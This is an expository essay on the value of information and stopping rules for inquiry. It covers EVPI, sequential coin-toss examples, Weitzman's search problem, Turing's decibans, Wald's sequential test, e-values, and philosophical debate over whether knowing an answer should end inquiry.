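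The expected net gain from sampling is the EVSI minus the expected cost of the study. A study is worth doing if its expected net gain is above zero, and the best study has the largest expected net gain.

The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is an upper limit on what any inquiry is worth, because nobody can do better than choose the best act in every state. In *Decision Tree Primer*, a company's best plan has an expected value of $1 million. If the company knew in advance whether it would get an import licence, the expected value would be $1.5 million, so it should never pay more than $0.5 million for information about the licence. A person can calculate EVPI without designing a study, and can then rule out any study that costs more. A high EVPI doesn't show that a study is worthwhile, since the available studies may reveal very little.

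The cost and the value of evidence have to be in the same units. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* contrasts Raiffa and Schlaifer's measure, the increase in expected utility, with the decision analyst Ronald Howard's, the most a person should pay for the information. The two measures agree if utility is proportional to money. For the coin, we can state the cost of a toss in units of utility.

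### Nine tosses of an untested coin

The untested coin from earlier has a uniform prior, and the optional bet on it wins 1 on heads and loses 9 on tails, so betting is worthwhile only if the probability of heads is above 9/10. After n heads in a row, the probability of another head is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight heads raise it to exactly 9/10, where betting and declining are equally good. Up to eight free tosses are therefore worth nothing, because no result can make betting better than declining.

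After nine heads in nine tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss is 10/11, and the bet is worth 10/11 − (9 × 1/11) = 1/11. With a uniform prior, every number of heads from 0 to 9 is equally likely, so the probability of nine heads is 1/10. If there are any tails, the probability of heads on the next toss is at most 9/11, and the person declines the bet. Nine free tosses are therefore worth 1/10 × 1/11 = 1/110, or about 0.009. More tosses would be worth more, but never more than 1/20, the value of learning the coin's exact chance of heads.

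Now suppose each toss costs 0.002. Nine tosses cost 0.018, about twice what they are worth. No other fixed number of tosses is worth buying either, because the value per toss peaks at about 0.0018, for 12 or 13 tosses.

The person can instead buy the tosses one at a time, up to nine, and stop at the first tail, since no later result within the limit could then make them bet. They always make the first toss, and they have a 1/2 chance of making the second, a 1/3 chance of making the third, and so on. On average they make 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/9, or about 2.8 tosses, which cost less than 0.006. Their chance of reaching nine heads is the same as if they had bought all the tosses at once, so the plan has a net gain of about 0.003.

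### Working backwards

The person can find the best stopping rule by backward induction, which means starting with the last possible observation and working back to the first. With a limit of nine tosses, the last decision comes after eight heads. The ninth toss costs 0.002 and has a 9/10 chance of leading to a bet worth 1/11, so tossing is worth about 0.080. Stopping is worth 0, so the person should toss.

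They can use this figure for the decision after seven heads. The eighth toss has an 8/9 chance of landing heads and putting them in a position worth 0.080. After subtracting the cost, tossing is worth about 0.069. Repeating the calculation gives these values:

| Heads so far, with no tails | Expected value of tossing again |
|---|---|
| 8 | 0.080 |
| 6 | 0.058 |
| 4 | 0.038 |
| 2 | 0.019 |
| 0 | 0.003 |

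All of them are above zero, so the person should start tossing and continue until the first tail or the ninth head. If there is no fixed limit, the lecture notes *Sequential Decisions* recommend solving the problem with a limit, raising the limit, and checking whether the rules converge to one that is best overall. Raising the limit to 17 tosses, for instance, increases the net gain to about 0.019.

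The shortcut of making one more observation only if that observation alone is worth its cost fails here. The first toss costs 0.002 and is worth nothing by itself, so a person using the shortcut never starts.

The shortcut does work in some problems. The main condition is that once the next observation isn't worth its cost, no later one will be. The following example meets this condition. Suppose a machine's fault is in one of two parts, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and replacing the wrong part costs 100. Each test costs 1 and has a 1/2 chance of identifying the faulty part, but otherwise shows nothing. Someone who must order all the tests in advance should order five, with an expected loss of 6.25, including the cost of the tests. Someone who tests until they find the fault has an expected loss of only 2, though with bad luck they could pay for a very long series of tests.

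The shortcut can also make a person continue too long. In another of the notes' examples, a gambler tosses a fair coin and may stop at any time. After n heads in a row, the reward for stopping is 2ⁿ × 2n/(n + 1), but a single tail reduces it to nothing. One more toss always raises the expected reward, so a gambler who looks only one toss ahead continues until a tail appears and wins nothing. No stopping rule is best, because a plan to stop after n tosses has an expected value of 2n/(n + 1), which increases with n.

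### Why a little evidence can be worth nothing

Economists know the pattern in the nine-toss case from a 1984 theorem by Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz. If a source of information reveals nothing, then under certain conditions the first small improvement in its quality adds no value. Later improvements can add some, so over some range each improvement is worth more than the last.

A weak finding barely changes a person's probabilities. If one act is clearly best, it remains best and the finding changes nothing. If the person can adjust the act continuously, they may adjust it slightly, but payoffs change very little close to the best setting. Chade and Schlee (2001) explain in *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* that people therefore won't buy small quantities of information, and that when its price falls far enough, they will go from buying none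 to buying a lot.

Spreading research evenly can also be a mistake. Frazier and Powell, in *Paradoxes in learning and the marginal value of information*, find that with many identical alternatives it is often better to ignore some of them completely. Suppose you have sixteen free tosses to divide between two untested coins, with a bet at 9 to 1 on each. Eight tosses of each coin are worth nothing, but sixteen of one are worth about 0.026.

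The theorem has exceptions. A person who is exactly indifferent between two acts can gain from very weak evidence, which is why a single toss had value for the bet at even odds. *Free Information Acquisition* (2023) points out that exact indifference must be rare in real life. The result also depends on how we measure the amount of information. On Whitmeyer's measure, returns never increase if people can get the experiment that is best for their decision.

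But people can rarely choose their experiments so freely. Someone who can only toss the coin has to make at least nine tosses before the evidence is worth anything. Chade and Schlee conclude that it is difficult to rule out increasing returns in any very general model, even when we count independent observations. So a person with little evidence shouldn't give up on inquiry just because a small study would be worthless, since a larger one may be worth its cost, especially if they can stop it early.

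### Choosing where to look

People searching for a job or a new technology often have several places to look. *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) represents these places as closed boxes. Each box has its own opening cost and contains an unknown reward, which may take time to discover. The searcher can open any number of boxes but keeps only the best reward.

Weitzman gives each box a reservation value, which is the sure reward that would make the searcher indifferent between taking it now and opening the box with that reward as a fallback. The searcher should open boxes in descending order of reservation value, and stop when the best reward found so far exceeds the reservation value of every unopened box.

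In his main example, an organization can develop two technologies but will use at most one. The interest rate is 10% per period.

| | Alpha | Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of research | 15 | 20 |
| Time needed | 1 period | 2 periods |
| Possible savings | 100 or 55, equally likely | 240 with probability 0.2, otherwise 0 |

Alpha is cheaper and faster, and its average savings are higher. Developing only alpha is worth 55.5, while developing only omega is worth 19.7. Yet the organization should start with omega. If z is the reservation value, then:

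For alpha: z = −15 + (0.5 × 100 + 0.5z)/1.1, so z is about 55.8

For omega: z = −20 + (0.2 × 240 + 0.8z)/1.21, so z is about 58.0

If omega succeeds, the organization stops and saves the cost of researching alpha. If omega fails, it develops alpha. This plan is worth 56.3, while the best plan that starts with alpha is worth 55.9. The gain is small, but the example shows that the option with the highest expected value isn't always the best one to investigate first. The best order depends on the chance of a reward high enough to end the search. For example, alpha's reservation value would still be 55.8 if its lower result were 0 instead of 55.

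Although each reservation value is calculated from a single box, following these values leads to the best plan because opening a box reveals its whole reward and teaches the searcher nothing about the other boxes. The rule is therefore less useful in research, where one failed project often suggests that similar projects will fail. Weitzman also assumes that the searcher must open a box before taking its reward. Doval (2017), in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*, drops that assumption, which is like letting an employer hire someone without an interview. She finds that both the best order and the best time to stop can change.

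### Enough evidence to act and enough to stop studying

Health economists apply value-of-information methods to new treatments, comparing the cost of a trial with its expected benefits to future patients. Willan, in *Bayesian Decision Theory and the Design and Analysis of Randomized Clinical Trials*, criticizes the usual way of planning and analysing trials because it relies instead on error probabilities that researchers set arbitrarily.

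Suppose a new drug has an 80% chance of being better than the current one, with a net benefit worth £300 per patient, and a 20% chance of being worse, with a net loss of £400. Switching has an expected gain of (0.8 × 300) − (0.2 × 400) = £160 per patient, or £1.6 million for 10,000 patients. A health service that required 95% confidence would keep the old drug and give up this expected gain.

The service can then decide separately whether to run a trial before these patients need treatment. Perfect information would let it avoid the £400 loss in the 20% of cases where the new drug is worse, so the EVPI is £80 per patient, or £800,000 in total. A trial that picked out the better drug 90% of the time would be worth £480,000. If it cost £200,000, the net gain would be £280,000. With only 1,000 future patients, the same trial would be worth £48,000, less than its cost, so the service should adopt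 the drug without it. A trial that was right only 75% of the time would be worth nothing however many patients there were, because an unfavourable result would only make the two drugs look equally good.

This is a strong argument against using one significance threshold for every treatment, but it depends on the 80% figure. A company that sells the drug has a reason to exaggerate that probability, and a fixed standard of proof makes that harder.

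The economist Michael Kremer makes a similar distinction for aid programmes in *How Much Evidence Is Enough?* (2016). He discusses mass treatment for intestinal worms, which the World Health Organization recommends where at least 20% of people are infected. Kremer says the evidence can't establish 20% as exactly the right cutoff, but because many governments follow the recommendation, the organization has to choose a figure now, using all the evidence it has.

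Whether to fund more research is a different decision. For Kremer, the value of new evidence is the probability that it will change a later decision, multiplied by the expected benefit of the change. Suppose a study has a 10% chance of moving the cutoff, and the better cutoff would be worth $50 million. The study is worth $5 million, so it is worth doing if it costs $2 million. While the study runs, governments can keep treating people under the existing cutoff.

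Kremer argues against dividing programmes into "unproven" ones that need research and "proven" ones that don't. He would test a promising teaching method in a few schools before using it widely, and keep checking for side effects after a drug goes on sale. He thinks people should typically keep collecting evidence long after they decide to act. This is plausible when monitoring costs little and the decision can still be reversed, but it doesn't follow from the formula alone. If the study had only a 1% chance of moving the cutoff, it would be worth $500,000, and the $2 million would be better spent on treatment.

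Kremer, who has researched deworming, acknowledges that researchers and charities can be biased towards their own programmes. He sees this as one reason to give randomized trials special importance, but not to ignore other evidence. He also expects worm infections to decline over the next 25 years as more people wear shoes and living conditions improve, so a programme that waits for perfect evidence will help fewer people.

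### The cost of working out whether to continue

These methods leave out the effort of using them. A person has to spend time estimating probabilities and working backwards, and that time might be worth more than the evidence. In *Knowledge*, Weatherson (2024) discusses the economist John Conlisk's version of this problem. Let P be the original decision and F(P) the same decision with the effort of deliberating included. Solving F(P) also takes effort, so the person seems to need to solve F(F(P)), and so on without end.

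Conlisk replies that the later problems become too convoluted to matter. Weatherson objects that a convoluted problem can still have serious consequences. F(F(P)) may also be harder to solve than P, so requiring people to solve it would be an odd way to deal with the cost of thinking.

Weatherson replies that a person can follow the best procedure for F(P) without calculating that it is the best. He cites the economist Frank Knight's 1921 discussion of Alfred Marshall's example of a boy picking berries. The boy stops when more berries no longer seem worth the effort, and he can do this sensibly without drawing utility curves. Any account of rules has to let people follow some rules without first consulting another, or nobody could ever start.

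Weatherson defends this standard against the objection that it is arbitrary and that we should judge people by whether they solve P. He points out that expected utility theory already allows for limited information, since it doesn't require people to choose the act that will in fact turn out best. He thinks we should make the same allowance for limited ability to calculate.

I think this convincingly explains how someone can stop rationally without an endless calculation, but it is less helpful to someone who doubts their habits are any good. The economist Miles Kimball suggests that people could occasionally think hard about a type of decision they face often, and then follow the resulting policy. For example, a shopper might spend one afternoon working out how carefully to compare groceries, instead of reconsidering it on every trip.

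Another reply is that people should satisfice. Weatherson uses this term for any way of choosing that accounts for the costs of searching and thinking. His example is a shopper who takes the nearest undamaged can of chickpeas, checks the date on the milk, and opens the egg carton to look for cracks. Some writers use "satisficing" more narrowly, for taking the first option that meets a set standard.

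That narrower policy is optimal when all of Weitzman's boxes are alike, in which case the searcher should accept the first reward above the boxes' shared reservation value. Suppose someone can inspect any number of flats at a cost of 2 each, and each flat's quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. The best policy is to take the first flat above 80, which gives an average result of 80 after search costs. Someone who guesses 70 instead will average about 78.3, a loss smaller than the cost of inspecting one more flat. Someone who takes the first flat they see will average only 48, and would do much better with even a rough rule.

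## Sequential tests and accumulated evidence

Some problems have a stopping rule that is both easy to follow and the best available. For example, when evidence arrives one piece at a time and bears on two rival hypotheses, a person can score each piece by how strongly it favours one hypothesis over the other, keep a running total, and stop when the total is far enough from zero. The score is the log-likelihood weight of the evidence, which differs from weight in Keynes's sense because it measures balance.

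### Adding up the evidence

The log-likelihood weight of evidence E for a hypothesis H against a rival H′ is

W = log [P(E | H) / P(E | H′)]

The likelihood ratio for evidence E is P(E | H) / P(E | H′), and the log-likelihood weight of E is the logarithm of this ratio. The weight is positive if E is more probable under H, negative if E is more probable under H′, and zero if E is equally probable under both. By Bayes' theorem, multiplying the old odds of H against H′ by the likelihood ratio gives the new odds. If two pieces of evidence are independent under each hypothesis, their likelihood ratios multiply, so their weights add.

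Alan Turing used this method to break codes during the Second World War. In *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography* (Turing, 2015), a wartime paper that Britain declassified long after his death, he measures evidence in decibans. The number of decibans is ten times the logarithm, to base 10, of the likelihood ratio. His example asks whether a man died of heart failure, using statistics that he admits are probably wrong:

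| What we know about the man | Share of heart-failure deaths | Share of other deaths | Ratio | Decibans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He died in bed | 2/3 | 1/4 | 8/3 | 4.3 |
| His father died of heart failure | 2/5 | 1/6 | 12/5 | 3.8 |
| His bedroom was on the ground floor | 1/2 | 1/20 | 10 | 10 |

The total is 18.1 decibans. Turing supposes that one man in five dies of heart failure, so the odds before this evidence are 1 to 4, or about −6 decibans. Adding the two figures gives 12.1 decibans, or odds of about 16 to 1 in favour of heart failure. The sum is right only if the three facts are independent among men who died of heart failure, and also among men who didn't. If sleeping downstairs made a man more likely to die in bed, for instance, adding both scores could count some of the evidence twice.

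I. J. Good, Turing's main statistical assistant in 1941, explains in *A. M. Turing's statistical work in World War II* (1979) that the ban, the unit of evidence, takes its name from the town of Banbury, where printers produced tens of thousands of sheets for recording the scores. The codebreakers called the process Banburismus. Good thought that a deciban, or perhaps half of one, was about the smallest change in evidence that people can perceive. One deciban raises a probability of 50% to about 56%. Turing didn't know that C. S. Peirce had used the same logarithm in 1878 and had called it "weight of evidence".

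Turing also calculated in advance how much evidence Banburismus could be expected to produce. In his model, the log-likelihood weight in favour of the true hypothesis follows a bell curve. If the average is 10 decibans, the standard deviation is about 9, and the evidence will favour the wrong hypothesis about one time in seven. Someone who decides beforehand how much evidence to gather will therefore sometimes finish with a total near zero and sometimes keep gathering long after the answer is clear.

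### Wald's test

Turing's solution was to let the total determine when to stop. According to the Institute of Mathematical Statistics, Banburismus was a Bayesian form of sequential analysis, the study of tests with no fixed number of observations, but the details stayed secret for decades. Abraham Wald developed the subject independently in the United States. Coleman, in *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman*, traces Wald's work to a wartime problem that the economists Milton Friedman and W. Allen Wallis met at Columbia University. Wald published his test in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945). It is called the sequential probability ratio test, and it works as follows:

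1. Choose two tolerated error rates: α, the probability of accepting H when H′ is true, and β, the probability of accepting H′ when H is true.
2. Set an upper bound of log[(1 − β)/α] and a lower bound of log[β/(1 − α)].
3. Start with a total of zero. After each observation, add its log-likelihood weight for H against H′.
4. If the total reaches the upper bound, stop and accept H. If it reaches the lower bound, stop and accept H′. Otherwise, make another observation.

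The lecture notes *The sequential probability ratio test* (2003) explain where the bounds come from. Suppose we accept H only when the likelihood ratio has reached B. Every series of observations that ends this way is then at least B times as probable under H as under H′. Together, these series have probability 1 − β under H and α under H′. So 1 − β is at least B × α, and α is at most (1 − β)/B. The same reasoning gives the lower bound. The error rates would be exactly as planned if the likelihood ratio always landed on a bound, but it usually goes slightly past, so the true rates differ a little.

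Suppose a coin has either a 0.6 or a 0.4 chance of heads, and a person wants to find out which, with an error rate of at most 5% either way. Each head multiplies the likelihood ratio by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, which adds about 1.76 decibans, and each tail subtracts the same amount. The total therefore depends only on how far heads is ahead of tails. The upper bound on the ratio is 0.95/0.05 = 19. A lead of 7 gives a ratio of about 17, which is too low, but a lead of 8 gives about 25.6. The person should toss until one side leads by 8 and then conclude that the coin favors that side.

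This rule is wrong 1/(1 + 25.6), or about 3.8%, of the time. If the coin has a 0.6 chance of heads, the lead of heads grows by an average of 0.2 per toss, and it averages about 7.4 when the person stops, after allowing for the mistakes. The average number of tosses is therefore 7.4/0.2 = 37. With a fixed number of tosses, the person would need about 65 by the normal approximation, or 67 by exact calculation, to keep both error rates at 5%, and nearly 80 to lower them to 3.8%.

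The sequential test saves tosses only on average. In about one case in nine, it takes more than 67 tosses, and no number is guaranteed to be enough. A person with a deadline has to give up some accuracy or some of the saving.

### The optimality theorem

In 1948 Wald and Wolfowitz proved that any test whose two error rates are no higher than those of Wald's test needs at least as many observations on average, whether H or H′ is true. The lecture notes call this result unexpectedly strong. Such a test can't finish sooner on average than Wald's under one hypothesis, even by taking longer under the other.

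The theorem assumes that the observations are independent and follow the same probability distribution, and that H and H′ both specify this distribution completely. It also doesn't cover how the test performs if neither hypothesis is true. If the coin is fair, for example, reaching a lead of 8 takes 64 tosses on average, nearly as many as the fixed test. If the person wants error rates of 1%, they need a lead of 12, which takes about 59 tosses on average if the chance of heads is 0.6 or 0.4. With a fair coin it takes 144, more than the 130 or so in a fixed test with the same error rates. The test therefore takes the most tosses on average when both hypotheses are equally wrong. Statisticians have since looked for tests that avoid this, and the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Sequential probability ratio test* cites several papers on keeping the largest expected number of observations low.

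### Bounds from costs and payoffs

In Wald's procedure, the person running the test chooses the error rates. Blackwell, Arrow and Girshick (1949), in *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems*, instead derived when to stop sampling from the loss from a wrong decision and the cost of each observation.

Let p be the person's probability for H. If p is 0, they should stop and choose H′. Suppose this is also best at some higher probability, such as 0.1. Then it must be best at every probability between 0 and 0.1, because the expected loss from any plan, including a plan to keep observing, is a straight line when plotted against p. A line that is no higher than another at two points can't be higher anywhere between them. So the person should choose H′ throughout one range of low probabilities and, by the same argument, H throughout one range of high probabilities. If there is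 a gap between these ranges, they should keep observing when p is in it.

If every observation costs the same and there is no limit on their number, the range of probabilities in which the person should keep observing stays fixed. Someone whose probability is 0.7 after a hundred tosses has the same choices and prospects as someone who starts at 0.7. Fixed bounds on the probability are equivalent to fixed bounds on the running total of evidence, so the best rule is Wald's test. Backward induction gives the same answer as the limit on observations increases indefinitely.

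The bounds now depend on the stakes. For the coin with a 0.6 or 0.4 chance of heads, suppose the two are equally probable at the start and both kinds of mistake cost the same. If we measure the cost of a mistake by the number of tosses it would pay for, the best rules are:

| Cost of a mistake | Stop at a lead of | Chance of a mistake | Average number of tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tosses | 4 | 16.5% | 13 |
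| 400 tosses | 8 | 3.8% | 37 |
| 4,000 tosses | 14 | 0.3% | 70 |

If avoiding a mistake is worth fewer than 10 tosses, the person should guess at once. Waiting for the lead of 8 that came from a 5% error rate is best only if avoiding a mistake is worth between about 330 and 470 tosses. Anyone who uses 5% by convention is acting as if it were worth that many.

### Balance without amount

Keynes's weight has no role in this test. A person who has seen 8 heads and no tails should stop, and so should a person who has seen 508 heads and 500 tails, because the odds are 25.6 to 1 in both cases. After 500 heads and 500 tails, a person should carry on as if they had never tossed the coin, and can expect to need another 37 tosses.

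Weight usually matters because more evidence makes a probability harder to move, but in this test more evidence does not have that effect. Whenever heads and tails are equal in number, the next head raises the probability of the 0.6 hypothesis from 1/2 to 0.6, whether the person has tossed the coin twice or a thousand times.

In 1878, Peirce argued that we can't judge a belief only by adding up the reasons for it and subtracting the reasons against it. He imagined drawing beans from a bag and putting each one back. Twenty black beans in a row are strong evidence that the next bean will be black. But if someone draws 1,010 black beans and 990 white ones, we should think the bag is about evenly mixed, even though black is again ahead by 20.

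Peirce's conclusion depends on what the bag might contain. If it must be either 60% or 40% black, a lead of 20 black beans makes the odds about 3,300 to 1 in favour of 60%, however many beans are drawn. But Peirce's bag could contain any proportion. If all proportions are equally probable beforehand, drawing 20 black beans in a row makes it practically certain that the bag is mostly black, while drawing 1,010 black beans out of 2,000 makes it only about 67% probable. The number of beans drawn matters in Peirce's case because the draws are also evidence of how uneven the mixture is.

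In practice, a person who sees 500 heads and 500 tails should also begin to doubt that the coin's chance of heads must be 0.6 or 0.4. That record is about 730 million times more probable with a fair coin than with either of those. Wald's test cannot detect this because it compares only the two original hypotheses.

### When the size of the difference is unknown

*Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling* (Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki, 2015) models a person choosing between two items, where each unit of time spent thinking reduces the payoff by a constant amount. The evidence is a running total that drifts towards the better item, faster if the difference in value is larger, with random noise on top. The person stops and chooses when the total reaches an upper or lower bound. If they know the size of the difference but not which item is better, the best bounds are constant, as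 in Wald's test. If the size is also uncertain, as it often is, the bounds should shrink towards zero and eventually be roughly proportional to 1/t, where t is the time spent thinking.

After a few observations, a total near zero may mean only that the person has not seen enough. If it is still near zero after many, they can infer that the options are nearly equal, so that choosing the wrong one would do little harm and finding the better one would take a long time. Herman Chernoff studied a closely related problem in the early 1960s, in which a mistake does more harm the larger the true difference is.

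Suppose each toss costs 0.001 in the earlier bet at even odds, which wins or loses 1. With a uniform prior, another toss is worth 0.1 after one head and one tail, so the person should make it. After 500 of each, neither another toss nor any longer series of tosses is worth its cost, so the person should stop and can either take or decline the bet. By contrast, suppose the coin's chance of heads is either 0.6 or 0.4. When heads and tails are equal in number, another toss moves the probability of heads on the next toss to 0.52 or 0.48. It is therefore worth 0.02 after two tosses or a thousand, and the person should keep going in both cases.

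Keynes was therefore right that the amount of evidence, as well as its balance, can affect when we stop gathering it. But in this model, having more evidence is a reason to stop at a smaller lead, and this effect comes entirely from the ordinary value of information.

Constant and narrowing bounds also predict different patterns in people's choices. With the 0.6 or 0.4 coin, a person who always waits for a lead of 8 is right about 96% of the time, whether they stop early or late. If they lower the required lead to 4 after fifty tosses, their decisions at that lead are right only about 84% of the time. Fudenberg and colleagues prove more generally that narrowing bounds make slow decisions less accurate than quick ones. In many laboratory experiments, people who take longer over a choice are less likely to pick the item they usually prefer.

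That fits narrowing bounds, but it doesn't establish that people narrow them for this reason. A deadline also narrows bounds, even when the cost of time is constant. The same paper also proves that any pattern of bounds is optimal for some way the cost of time might change. To learn why someone stopped, an experimenter needs separate evidence about that person's cost of time.

### Whether the stopping rule changes what the data show

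Statisticians disagree about whether a researcher's reason for stopping matters once the data are in. Suppose one researcher plans to toss a coin 12 times, while another plans to toss until the third tail. Both get the same sequence, with 9 heads and 3 tails, ending in a tail. Each then calculates a p-value, which is the probability, if the coin is fair, of a result at least as favourable to heads as the one they got. The p-value is 0.073 for the first researcher and 0.033 for the second, because their plans allowed different possible results. By the usual 5% standard, only the second has found evidence that the coin favours heads.

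For a Bayesian, this difference is a mistake. Parmigiani (2012) explains why in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*. The probability of getting certain data and stopping there is the probability of the data under a hypothesis multiplied by the probability that the stopping rule would have led the researcher to continue until then and stop. The second factor depends only on the data, so it is the same under every hypothesis and cancels out of the likelihood ratio. Both researchers should therefore have the same odds and make the same decision.

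Critics point to a researcher who tosses a coin, checks the p-value after every toss, and stops as soon as it falls below 0.05. Even if the coin is fair, the p-value will eventually fall below 0.05 if the researcher never gives up. Even ten evenly spaced checks on ordinary measurements raise the chance of a false positive from 5% to about 19%. It seems wrong to treat such a result like one from a study with a planned end.

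Bayesians reply that the fault is in the p-value. If H′ is true, the probability that the likelihood ratio for H will ever reach k is at most 1/k, whatever the stopping rule. The proof uses the same reasoning as Wald's bounds. Every series of observations that ends when the ratio first reaches k is at least k times as probable under H as under H′. These series have a total probability of at most 1 under H, and therefore at most 1/k under H′. Suppose a dishonest researcher has a coin with a 0.4 chance of heads and will stop only when heads is ahead by 8. The researcher has about a 3.9% chance of ever getting there, even with unlimited tosses.

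The guarantee covers hypotheses chosen in advance, so a careless Bayesian can still be misled. Suppose someone starts with a uniform prior and tosses a coin until their 95% range for the chance of heads excludes 1/2. If the coin is exactly fair, they are certain to exclude the truth eventually. The medical statistician Peter Armitage raised a problem of this kind in a discussion with Savage. A Bayesian can answer that a uniform prior assigns zero probability to the coin being exactly fair. Someone who takes that possibility seriously should give it a positive probability, such as 1/2, and the guarantee then applies. If they start from 1/2 and the coin is fair, they have at most a 5% chance of ever reaching odds of 20 to 1 against fairness. This is a good answer, but it makes the protection depend on having the right hypotheses in the prior.

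The argument that the stopping rule cancels out also assumes that the person sees all the data, and that the researcher had no other relevant information when deciding to stop. If researchers publish only the series that ended well, readers need to know about the rest. Medical regulators have a further reason to care about stopping rules, because they must approve trial designs before there are any data and want to know how often each design would let through a useless drug. For a person with a complete record who is deciding whether to act or toss again, the Bayesian answer is the useful one, because the results they might have got under a different plan don't affect the consequences of either choice.

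### Evidence that stays valid whenever one stops

Statisticians have recently developed a measure of evidence, the e-value, that keeps its error guarantee under any stopping rule and requires no prior probability for the hypotheses. *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (2025), a book by Aaditya Ramdas and Ruodu Wang, sets out the theory. An e-value is a nonnegative number, calculated from the data, whose average is at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true. The likelihood ratio is an example. If the coin has a 0.4 chance of heads, a toss multiplies the ratio by 1.5 with probability 0.4 and by 2/3 with probability 0.6, for an average of exactly 1. Turing had noticed that the expected likelihood ratio against a true hypothesis is 1, a fact Good calls simple and curious.

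We can think of an e-value as a gambler's money. The gambler starts with 1 unit and bets against the hypothesis at odds that would be fair if it were true. If the hypothesis is true, no betting system has more than a 1 in 20 chance of ever turning 1 unit into 20. So a researcher can check the total after every observation, reject the hypothesis if the total reaches 20, and still have at most a 5% chance of rejecting a true hypothesis.

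The gambler can test whether a coin is fair without a specific rival hypothesis. Before each toss, they split their money between heads and tails in proportion to how probable they think each is. They start from a uniform prior, so the first split is equal. The money on the correct outcome doubles, and the rest is lost. If 66 of the first 100 tosses land heads, the gambler has about 21.6 units and can reject the hypothesis that the coin is fair. If 61 land heads, they have only about 1.4. A researcher who had planned exactly 100 tosses and checked only at the end could use the usual two-sided test at the 5% level and reject fairness with 61 heads. The gambler's test is stricter because it allows them to stop at any time.

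E-values also make it easier to continue other people's research. Suppose a study produces an e-value of 5, and another team runs a second study because the first looks promising. If the second e-value is 4, the team can multiply the two and reject the hypothesis at a threshold of 20. This works even though the second study depended on the first one's result, as long as the second e-value would average at most 1, given that result, if the hypothesis were true. Multiplying p-values would not give a valid p-value.

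An e-value controls how often people reject a true hypothesis, but it doesn't account for the cost of the tosses or the consequences of a mistake. If the coin is fair, a person who keeps tossing until they have 20 units has at least a 95% chance of never stopping, so anyone who has to pay for each toss also needs a rule for giving up.

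## Whether knowing the answer ends an inquiry

In ordinary life, people often stop gathering evidence without calculating anything. Someone looking for their keys stops when they find them, and it seems natural that someone looking for the answer to a question should stop once they know it. Philosophers have recently debated this idea a good deal. It matters here because a person can know something on fairly thin evidence.

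Suppose a traveller on a platform asks another passenger whether the next train stops at her station. He correctly says it does, and she has no reason to distrust him. Her evidence is good, but it consists of one stranger's word, and her probability that the train stops there is 0.95. She could walk over to the departure board, which would settle the matter and let her take a different train if necessary. The walk lowers her utility by 1 unit. If she boards without checking and the train doesn't stop there, she loses 10 units if she is going home for a quiet evening, but 1,000 if she is going to a job interview.

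### Stopping at knowledge

The philosopher Jane Friedman argued in 2017 that people who know the answer to a question should not be inquiring into it. Willard-Kyle, in *The Knowledge Norm for Inquiry*, calls this the Ignorance Norm and finds an early version in Plato, who wrote that someone who knows a thing has no need to inquire into it. Some of the support comes from language, since "I know the train stops there, but does it?" sounds very odd. Friedman's explanation is that inquiring into a question involves suspending judgment about it, so someone who knows and inquires treats the same question as both settled and open.

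The norm forbids this combination but leaves open which half to give up. Christoph Kelp and others hold that knowledge is the aim of inquiry, which would be a reason to keep the knowledge and stop inquiring. In *Valuable ignorance*, Willard-Kyle (2022) states a stopping rule that fits this view. Under his Knowledge Rule, a person who has taken up a question should close it if and only if they would then know the answer. Closing a question means believing an answer outright, rather than merely thinking it probable.

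If one honest passenger's word is enough for knowledge, the traveller should believe him and stop. The rule applies wherever she is going, so she should also stop before the interview. That is hard to accept, because looking at the board would then be worth 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 units and would lose her only 1. A defender could set a higher standard for knowledge and deny that she knows. But she would then lack knowledge on the quiet evening too, when looking is worth only 0.5. Willard-Kyle points out that people can abandon a question without closing it, so she could still get on the train. But her reason for stopping would then be something other than knowledge.

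### Inquiring beyond knowledge

Willard-Kyle states the Knowledge Rule and rejects it. Just as a student who wants an A has good reason to keep studying after she has done enough to pass, an inquirer can aim for certainty or for more justification than knowledge requires. Suppose a detective has gone through 19 of 20 bins of evidence and would know that the suspect was innocent if she made up her mind now. It seems fine for her to look in the last bin before she does. Willard-Kyle still accepts the Ignorance Norm. On his account, the detective doesn't yet know because she hasn't formed the belief, and her ignorance is useful because it keeps the question open.

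Woodard argues in *Why Double-Check?* (2022) that a person can know something and double-check it at the same time. In one example, two students take a mathematics exam, and both know many of the answers. The better-prepared student finishes early and checks her work, while the other has no time to. If double-checking destroyed knowledge, the better-prepared student would know less than the other while she was checking, which Woodard thinks is the wrong result.

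Woodard lists several things a person might gain by double-checking, including certainty, knowledge that they know, and protection against different kinds of error. Another is resilience, which connects double-checking with evidential weight. For example, if someone packed a bottle of hot sauce on Monday and is 90% confident on Thursday that it is in the bag, looking again makes later evidence less likely to overturn that belief.

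Archer, in *Wondering about What You Know*, also rejects the Ignorance Norm, on the grounds that wondering can do more than take someone from ignorance to knowledge. Haziza (2023), in *Inquiring and Making Sure*, defends knowledge as the aim of inquiry but thinks it can be rational to pursue an aim after achieving it. On this view, people who double-check are making sure that they know. So even if inquiry aims at knowledge, it doesn't follow that people must stop as soon as they have it.

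These arguments permit the traveller to look at the board before the quiet evening as well as before her interview, but they don't establish whether either look is worth the walk. Woodard accepts that repeated checking eventually becomes irrational, but the paper is mainly about the first recheck.

### Checking again and again

Friedman (2019), in *Checking Again*, accepts that someone who already knows the answer may sometimes double-check, but argues that there is a limit. She imagines a person who turns off the stove, then checks the dial, feels the burner, and asks a neighbour and then a friend to go and look. Each test improves the person's evidence, but Friedman thinks that continuing to check eventually becomes a mistake, even setting aside the wasted time.

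Friedman argues that rechecking reopens a question, and that reopening a question involves suspending judgment about it. Suspending judgment needs justification, just as belief does, and evidence can become strong enough to make it unjustified. For example, it would be unreasonable to suspend judgment about where your mother is while you are having lunch with her. Once the evidence about the stove is that strong, the person can't genuinely check again without holding an unjustified attitude. Friedman concludes that they may have reason to stop even if they know another test would improve their evidence.

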